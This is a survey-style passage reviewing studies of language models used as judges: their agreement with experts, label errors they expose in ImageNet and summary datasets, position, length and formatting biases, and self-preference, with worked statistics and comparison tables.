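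*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that, on new comparisons in biology, the trained model matched specialists' labels 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, which was more often than scientists agreed with one another. So specialists share some tastes that off-the-shelf judges lack and that a small model can learn. But the specialists' labels remain the standard, because the model is both trained on them and tested against them.

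### Checklists and open judgement

Judges may do well when they have explicit criteria to check and badly when they must decide for themselves what is good. The EuroExec results are a better test of this than a comparison between studies, because the same people and the same judge graded the same answers both ways.

The checklist mainly helped the experts agree with each other. The correlation between two experts' scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.29 for the five qualities and 0.52 for the checklist. A checklist leaves graders less to disagree about because its author has already decided what matters. The judge's agreement with the experts improved less. Its τ rose from 0.48 to 0.51 with an individual expert and from 0.54 to 0.55 with the average of two experts.

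The judge agreed with the experts fairly well even on the open ranking, so the lack of a checklist can't be the only reason for the poor results on research proposals. Another likely reason is that the business answers came from six models of very different ability, whereas the proposals all came from one model and passed through the same filter. On MT-Bench, too, GPT-4 agreed with people less when the models being compared were closely matched.

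Explicit criteria can also leave out part of what specialists value. Arnal and colleagues compared each expert's preference ranking with the same expert's other marks. The ranking agreed more closely with the marks for the five qualities (τ = 0.77) than with the checklist (τ = 0.67). Experts sometimes preferred an answer that met fewer checklist items, so a judge that marked the checklist perfectly would still get those preferences wrong.

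### Summaries that people wrongly called faithful

Nobody knows how a proposed research project would turn out, so when a judge model disagrees with a specialist about a proposal, it is hard to avoid counting the disagreement as the model's mistake. When the task is to check a summary against a document or a label against a photograph, researchers can check the original to see which was right. Two studies from 2026 did this with labels from human annotators.

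*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that researchers use to test automatic fact-checkers. A summary should count as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. The collections usually have only one human label per summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators often accepted summaries that were mostly right.

Five small open models judged each sentence separately, and their verdicts were combined in two ways. Suppose a summary has three sentences and one is false. The minimum of the verdicts 1, 1 and 0 is 0, as the strict rule requires, while the mean is 0.67. If annotators followed the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean, as long as the judges are accurate enough.

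For all five judges, the human labels on two of the four collections correlated better with the mean than with the minimum. With Qwen3 32B, the largest judge, the correlation on the HaluEval collection was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two collections, the mean did better for three of the five judges.

The judges' own mistakes could have produced this pattern, because a single false alarm changes a summary's minimum from 1 to 0. A judge that wrongly flags one sentence in ten will flag at least one sentence in 57% of fully faithful eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3 32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst judge was wrong on up to 29%. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the error rate at which their conclusion would fail,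 and every judge was below it on every collection.

To find individual mistakes in the human labels, an annotator reviewed summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. The annotator compared 78 flagged sentences with the source documents and found that 61 were unfaithful. The share ranged from 5 out of 10 in one collection to 24 out of 27 in another. The errors included invented details and claims attributed to the wrong person.

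The annotator settled these disputes by checking the source document, which did not clearly support the judges in the remaining 17 cases. Relying on the judges alone would have replaced some correct labels with wrong ones, even when five judges agreed. The 61 may also be slightly too high, because the annotator reviewed only sentences that the judges had flagged and may have been inclined to find fault. The MT-Bench raters who changed their votes after seeing GPT-4's verdict were open to a similar influence.

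Some of the labels may have become wrong when the datasets were combined. The original datasets used different labelling schemes, and the collections reduce them all to a single yes or no. An annotator who gave a summary a good overall mark may have answered the original question correctly, even if the converted label is wrong. A fact-checker that overlooks an occasional false sentence will agree with such labels more often than one that catches it.

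### Photographs with the wrong label

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to test image recognition, and in two harder collections modelled on it. Each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images has one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog. Two later projects had people relabel all 50,000 images. Guo's main standard is one of these projects, ReImageNet, in which annotators drew a box around every object they noticed. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

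Guo first tested 66 image classifiers, which are models that only name what is in a picture. Of the images where all 66 disagreed with the label, 61% were mislabeled, so unanimous disagreement is a very good sign of where to look for errors. But the label was right for the other 39%, so always siding with the classifiers would have introduced many new mistakes.

Guo then used two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and counted an image as mislabelled when both flagged it. Precision is the share of flagged images whose labels were wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that both models flagged.

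| Images | Checked against | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, chosen at random | ReImageNet | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, chosen because classifiers failed | ReImageNet | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | ReImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from other sources | One annotator | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | One annotator | 10% | – | 0.07 |

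On the images that classifiers failed, the judges agreed with ReImageNet about as well as ReaL, the other human relabelling, did. Scored by Guo in the same way, ReaL had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81. The judges raised fewer false alarms than ReaL did but missed more errors. The comparison may slightly favour the judges, because multimodal models assisted ReImageNet's annotators and models may share blind spots.

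The judges did poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that an older classifier had misidentified. They flagged only 4% of a sample of 600 images. Nobody had relabelled the set, so Guo asked one person to label 200 of the images without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could decide on a label for 140 and found that 14 of the original labels were wrong. The judges had caught one of these errors. People had already selected clear pictures of single objects when they built ImageNet-A, so the remaining errors are probably hard to spot.

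Guo also tried to correct the judges' estimate of 4% using the error rates the judges had shown on ImageNet images. The corrected estimate was between 0% and 3%, even further from the annotator's 10%. The error rates measured on one set of images did not apply to the other, although both sets contained ordinary photographs and used labels from the same list.

The annotator was not a perfect reference either. On a separate set of images with known true labels, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. The 60 ImageNet-A images marked as unclear add more uncertainty, but even if all 60 were labelled correctly, 7% of the 200 would still be wrong, well above the judges' figure.

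## Experiments that change only position, length or style

Researchers can find some of a judge's errors without knowing which answer is right. They show it a question with two answers and record its verdict. Then they change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and ask again. If the verdict changes, either one of the verdicts was wrong or the judge's choice was arbitrary.

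Judges also change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. How often they do so depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every unaltered prompt twice. On ordinary user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts the second time. They attribute to an edit only the changes above this rate, which they call the excess. If adding a sentence to the prompt changes 15% of verdicts, for example, the excess is 6 percentage points.

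A judge that ignored the answers could pass every test of this kind, so a good set of tests also includes changes that should alter the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND that includes both kinds of change. Some tests reformat, paraphrase, lengthen or shorten a model's response, and others reverse the correct verdict. In preliminary experiments, Dev and colleagues found no judge that was reliable on every benchmark they tried.

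### Swapping two answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers. Three models then judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%.

Some of the answers were so alike that people could not have told them apart either, so we would expect a judge to change its choice at random in some pairs when the answers swapped places. Random changes should favour the first and second positions about equally often, but GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 24 pairs and whichever came second in only 4. Chance would produce such an uneven split about once in 5,000 tries. Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 60 pairs and the second in none. Part of its preference was for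 the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues changed which answer had that name, Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs and the second in 29%.

Norman and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, showing 21 judges the MT-Bench comparisons in both orders. Their position bias score, the distance from an even split of wins between the two positions, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For some judges, they also measured self-agreement over repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, and the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped positions.

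| Judge | Self-agreement | Position bias | Verdicts changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, is highly repeatable but strongly biased. Swapping the order of the answers changes nearly as many of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts as Qwen's, but the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 also changes its verdicts more often when the prompt stays the same, so much of its switching is probably noise. Repeating each judgment and taking a vote would help MiniMax M2.7 but do almost nothing for Qwen 3 8B.

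The exact size of these bias scores is doubtful. If a judge never declares a tie, its score is at most half the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap positions, but Qwen's score is as large as that whole share. Either ties have distorted the score, or Norman and colleagues reported the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice the distance of either share from one half.

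Newer models did not always do better on this test. GPT-5.4's bias score was higher than GPT-4o's 0.045, but Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning.

Position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better. Swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 17% of verdicts on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is not, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B, which got a third of JudgeBench wrong, changed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. The share fell to 2% on JudgeBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged almost every pair correctly.

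A test can also be too easy to reveal position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found position scores of 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. Soumik concludes that position bias has become negligible, probably because of better training. But Zheng and colleagues found that the judges of 2023 also called a tie every time the answers were identical, including Claude v1, which favoured the first of two slightly different answers three times out of four.

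Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated the position effect separately from the quality of the answers. They added a constant *k* to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of the judge choosing the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_first − *s*_second + *k*))).

*k* is zero when position has no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's *k* was 1.42, so it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-chat's *k* was −2.40, so it would choose the first only 8% of the time.

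Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.015 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. Xu and colleagues' results may differ partly because they made the judges reply with a single letter. Another reason may be that the position effect, *k*, matters little when one answer is clearly better. If the second answer is better by 5 points on the statistical model's scale, it wins 99.3% of the time without a position effect and 97.3% with one.

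### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge would prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time if it had no position bias, but coming first adds 20 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning. A then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the position effect cancels out and doesn't need to be measured.

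Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Judging each pair once in a random order avoids this, and Zheng and colleagues consider it effective on a large scale. However, the position effect then cancels only on average, and the result contains more random error.

The cancellation is exact only if the position effect is the same size for every pair. The effect can't be the same size when the answers are very unequal, because a judge that already prefers A 95% of the time can't prefer it 20 points more often. In the model used by Xu and colleagues, swapping the answers reverses the direction of *k*'s effect. Averaging the two probabilities may therefore change the size of the better answer's lead, but it never puts the worse answer ahead.

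Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule on MT-Bench, which counts conflicting verdicts as ties. In the example, if the two verdicts are independent, A wins both in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4), B wins both in 12% (0.2 × 0.6), and the other 56% are ties. A still leads by 20 points, the same margin as 60% against 40%.

Those ties can lower a judge's accuracy. Soumik applied the rule to LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is often superficially appealing. Accuracy fell for all five judges, by 11 points for GPT-4o and by 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMBar contains no true ties, so every tie counts as an error, whereas a guess would be right half the time. On a sample from MT-Bench, where the human label was a tie in 24% of cases, the same rule raised agreement for all five judges, by up to 5 points.

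Judging each pair in both orders does not correct other biases, since a longer answer is longer in either position. Xu and colleagues tested this on five judges that preferred elaborate answers. Each judge compared 30 answers in pairs, and the researchers measured how many of the five best answers were ranked at the top. Ordinary win-counting identified 61% of them, as did taking a majority vote over both orders.

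### Longer answers

Three tests of verbosity bias seem to contradict one another. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91%), but GPT-4 did so in only 2 (9%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 28%.

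Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that verbosity bias has become small, but warn that they used only one prompt and one measure.

Xu and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that contained the same facts, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to one answer in each pair. GPT-4o-mini, also one of the 21 judges, preferred the elaborated answer every time. When they added obvious filler instead, the model preferred the shorter answer.

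The results differ largely because the tests measure different things. A fairly good judge will notice when a list makes every point twice, but an empty clause that sounds expert can pass for extra substance. A judge could reject the repetitive list and still be misled by the empty clause, so its overall preference for length might be close to zero.

Correlations across ordinary answers are also hard to interpret because longer answers are sometimes better. Xu and colleagues show this with GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar. In the ordinary pairs, the better answer was longer 56% of the time, and the judge chose the longer answer 55% of the time. In one group of pairs designed to mislead, the better answer was longer only 13% of the time, but the judge still chose the longer one 40% of the time. A preference for length is a bias only if it exceeds what the quality of the answers justifies. Xu and colleagues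 also prove that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from a justified preference for longer answers.

The correlations Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs judged in both orders, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014, which is more than any of the 21 judges showed. Pooling the two orders may have cancelled the effect of length, just as it cancels the effect of position.

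Soumik found clear length preferences in some of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and an expanded version of each that was meant to add detail but no new facts. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, though their correlations in the other study were 0.001 and 0.003. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers.

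Sixteen of the 50 "expanded" answers turned out shorter than the originals. To test whether the judges could detect useful length, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro can therefore detect missing content, but they also reward length that adds nothing.

### Headings, bullets and bold type

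Soumik's largest effects came from formatting. One answer in each pair used markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, while the other gave the same content in plain prose. Each judge saw 50 pairs in both orders. A score of +1 means the judge always chose markdown, and −1 means it always chose prose. The scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing |
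|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Markdown can make a calculation easier to follow, which may explain some of the preference for it in mathematics. But this advantage seems unlikely to justify choosing the markdown version every time when the content is the same.

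A formatting bias can decide a comparison between models. If a tie counts as half a win, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.68 means that the markdown answer wins 84% of the time. Suppose two models are equally good, but one uses markdown in half of its answers and the other never does. Claude Sonnet 4 would give the first model 84% of the wins on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, for a win rate of 67%. These errors would favour one of the systems being judged, which a reference evaluator's errors must not do.

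Of the several remedies Soumik tried, telling the judge to reason step by step before deciding reduced the formatting bias the most, but it only lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The instruction also made GPT-4o favour longer answers, raising its length score from −0.04 to +0.26. Judging in both orders changed the formatting scores by 0.06 at most.

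Another remedy combined step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide with five criteria and judging in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, the largest improvement on that benchmark, but the model's formatting bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A higher agreement rate therefore does not prove that a remedy has reduced a particular bias.

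Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them. Soumik did not test this in the study, but a judge can't favour markdown if both answers use it equally. The drawback is that users sometimes ask for specific formatting.

### Whether people do the same

Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in the same 30 pairs to see whether human readers share the preference for markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

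The sample is very small, and one of the two annotators was the study's author. With sampling error alone, the human preference for markdown could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%. The most biased judges are well outside that range, but a judge that chose markdown 73% of the time may not differ much from people.

Other studies suggest that people have some of the same biases. Lukassen and colleagues cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that invented references and rich formatting influence people as well as models. They also cite *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do.

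An agreement rate cannot reveal a bias that people and judges share, but experiments that keep the content fixed can detect it in both.

### Stronger judges

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same twelve tests on two models from 2024 or earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026. Position bias has shrunk the most. Swapping the order of the answers changed verdicts more often than repeating the same comparison did, by 37 and 21 percentage points for the two older judges but by at most 6 points for any of the newer ones.

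The preference for empty elaboration also seems to fade in stronger judges. In tests by Xu and colleagues, elaborating an answer helped it about as much as a 1.78-point gain in quality on the Bradley–Terry scale when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The equivalent gain was 0.98 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 with GPT-5.1 and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Llama 3.1 8B found only half of the five best answers, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all of them. However, they tested GPT-5.1 on only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 on one.

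Judge models used to favour padded answers, but newer ones tend to mark them down. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five newer judges switched to the worse one too often, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured padded answers. Most tests would miss this because they pad only the worse answer, so a judge that marks down padding appears to judge well. Some of the switches may have been justified. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer, so padding could have removed much of its advantage.

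Tone and citations affect the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. To test tone, Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. For example, a wrong answer about which of two decimals is larger included a lament about the cruelty of reality. To test citations, they added an invented book, web address or quotation to an answer. Adding such a citation to the better answer tends to make current judges prefer the other one. That may be reasonable, since some of the citations were implausible, but only a test with real citations could settle whether it is.

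Averaged over all twelve tests, the excess was 14.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the five newer judges. On questions with definite answers, padding and emotional rewriting lowered the newer judges' accuracy by 12 to 17 points and GPT-4o's by 12. By these measures, judges have not become less biased overall since GPT-4o.

Biases can also return when developers turn a language model into a cheaper judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models, which give a probability for each answer without writing any text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five newer judges. When the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 points, while the two models built on it had excesses of 26 and 27 points. Lukassen and colleagues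 can't say whether the extra training or the lack of a written explanation caused the increase.

The decision models' probabilities helped identify which verdicts most of the biases might reverse. Across nine of the twelve tests combined, the altered prompts reversed 30% of the verdicts to which a model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could therefore send the uncertain cases to another evaluator. This would not work for an emotional tone or for a citation on the better answer, because both also reversed confident verdicts.

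The other evaluator would also have to make different mistakes. The decision models and the newer language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. In the test of tone, some rewritten answers misled almost every judge and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the answers that misled almost every judge may be hard for any model to judge, or that GPT-4-Turbo may have made them worse when it changed their tone. They say that only people judging the same answers could tell which explanation is right. If the first is right, a panel of models would do little better than one.

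## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

A strong model may rank its own answers first because they are better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

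Self-preference means favouring one's own answer more than its quality warrants, so measuring it requires a separate estimate of quality. Experiments must also distinguish favouritism from ordinary mistakes, because a judge that misses an error in its own answer might have missed the same error in another model's answer.

### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B pairs of news summaries. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the better summary. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to change how well they recognised their own summaries. The relationship between self-recognition and self-preference was roughly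 linear.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggested familiarity instead. They found that judges rate text with low perplexity more highly than people do. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) the probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) explains how perplexity could produce self-preference. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text also has low perplexity when the same model judges it. The text may have low perplexity for a related model too.

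A reader of Panickssery's paper offered a third explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum. To grade an answer, a judge has to solve the problem again, and two runs of one model agree more often than two different models do. The judge would then accept its own mistakes because it repeats them, even if it did not recognise its own text.

### Two measures of self-preference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference by subtracting a model's true win rate from the win rate it gives itself. They estimate the true win rate from the votes of three other models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons. Another common measure is how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer should lose.

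Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Its answer is better on 60 questions and worse on 40. The judge votes for itself on 54 of the 60 and on 16 of the 40, or 70 times in all. Its win-rate gap is 70 − 60 = 10 points, and it votes for itself on 40% of the questions where its answer is worse.

The two measures are connected. If *w* is the judge's true win rate, *u* the share of its worse answers that it votes for, and *v* the share of its better answers that it votes for, then

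win-rate gap = (1 − *w*) × *u* − *w* × (1 − *v*).

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. Out of 100 comparisons, the judge wrongly picks its own answer 16 times and wrongly rejects it 6 times.

Neither measure separates favouritism from poor judgment. A judge that picks at random favours nobody, but it still chooses its own answer half the time when that answer is worse. If its true win rate is 8%, its win-rate gap is 42 points.

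### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. It works as follows:

1. Find the questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or at least worse than a rival's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's, averaged over both orders.
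3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also loses to the same rival on the same question, and ask the judge again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the differences over all the questions.

If the judge is merely bad at these questions, it should vote for the other model's wrong answer about as often as for its own, so any excess of votes for its own wrong answers is self-preference.

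In the example, the judge voted for its own worse answer on 16 of 40 questions, or 40%. Suppose that it votes for the replacement on 14 of the same 40, or 35%. Only the difference, 2 votes or 5 percentage points, can then be attributed to favouritism, which is 87.5% less than the original 40%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 16 models, nearly all from 2024 or earlier. Their detailed results cover 54 combinations of judge and task. On average, the judge's uncertainty explains 89.6% of the measured self-preference if the four combinations on news summaries are excluded, or 93.5% if they are included. The remaining self-preference is statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations (52%), close to the 51% in the abstract. The detailed results support the introduction's description of the 89.6% figure, but the abstract attaches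 that figure to the findings that remain significant.

These percentages make the remaining bias look smaller than it is. They are measured from the judge's raw rate of voting for its own worse answer, which would be 50% if it chose at random, so much of what the control removes was never good evidence of bias. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that voted for the other model's wrong answer more often than for their own. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was 75%, and the judge was still about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for its own worse answer than for another model's. The largest gap was 23 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions.

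The control also changes which judges look biased. Chen and colleagues found that larger models favour themselves less. Roytburg and colleagues reused Chen's data, so we can compare the two measures for three sizes of Qwen2.5, each judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Judge | Win-rate gap | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
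| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.7 points | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 points | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model has by far the largest win-rate gap, but it was almost certainly guessing. The larger models look nearly fair by that measure because the wins they wrongly give themselves are mostly offset by deserved wins they miss. They reject most bad answers but are about twice as lenient with their own. On multiple-choice questions, the excess also rose steadily with size, from 3 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

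On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference, the excess was negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for another model's losing summary than for their own. Flawed matching may explain this. Two summaries can both lose to a third and still differ in quality, and some of GPT-4's replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, that may have written better summaries. GPT-5 also decided which summaries had lost, so the result depends on another model judge.

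The matching is more reliable for questions with definite answers. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a judge just repeats its own mistake by keeping only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Across mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B still favoured its own version by 12 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 13, while Llama 3.1 8B did not favour its own. For the two larger judges, something in the wording or the reasoning must also have mattered.

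### Newer judges

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the same control with more recent models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored, from 0 to 10, 20 models' answers to 100 prompts. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given one of the two both times in 43% of pairs, so its self-preference, the difference between these rates, is 31 percentage points.

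Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the opposite extreme from LongCat, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. A judge biased against its own answers would also be unsuitable as a reference standard, because its errors would still depend on whose answer it was grading.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair could be the one they counted, so the baseline is in effect half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for indecision, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

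The two answers in a pair may not be equally good either. Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 on 52% of the answers. Three people who sorted difficult cases into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic method on 80% of pairs. The method is therefore a reasonable approximation, but some quality differences must remain.

Of the thirteen models that could usually identify the better of two clearly unequal answers, six still favoured their own answers, four favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. The results show no clear relationship between capability and bias, although the paper's introduction suggests that stronger models are often more biased.

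Judges also favour their own answers when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges mark answers against criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They measured how often each judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models.

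On the software tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. GPT-5 would have a ratio of 20 if, for example, it overlooked 40% of its own failures but only 2% of other models'.

However, the ratio compares different sets of failures. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its failures were probably subtle, while weaker models also failed easy tests with obvious bugs. Any judge would miss more of the subtle failures. Pombal and colleagues state that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 still does not measure favouritism alone. Comparing only tests that both models failed, as in Roytburg's design, would probably give a smaller ratio. On the instruction-following criteria, nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two judges' ratios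 were clearly above 1.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one. Self-preference is the average rank that the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. The average ranks in the table were calculated from the published biases and win rates.

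| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.3 |

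All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers from the middle of the list almost to the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of its competitors' answers, but this was mostly justified, because the other judges also ranked it first overall. Its score of +1.0 is about the highest it could get, since an answer that others rank second can rise only one place.

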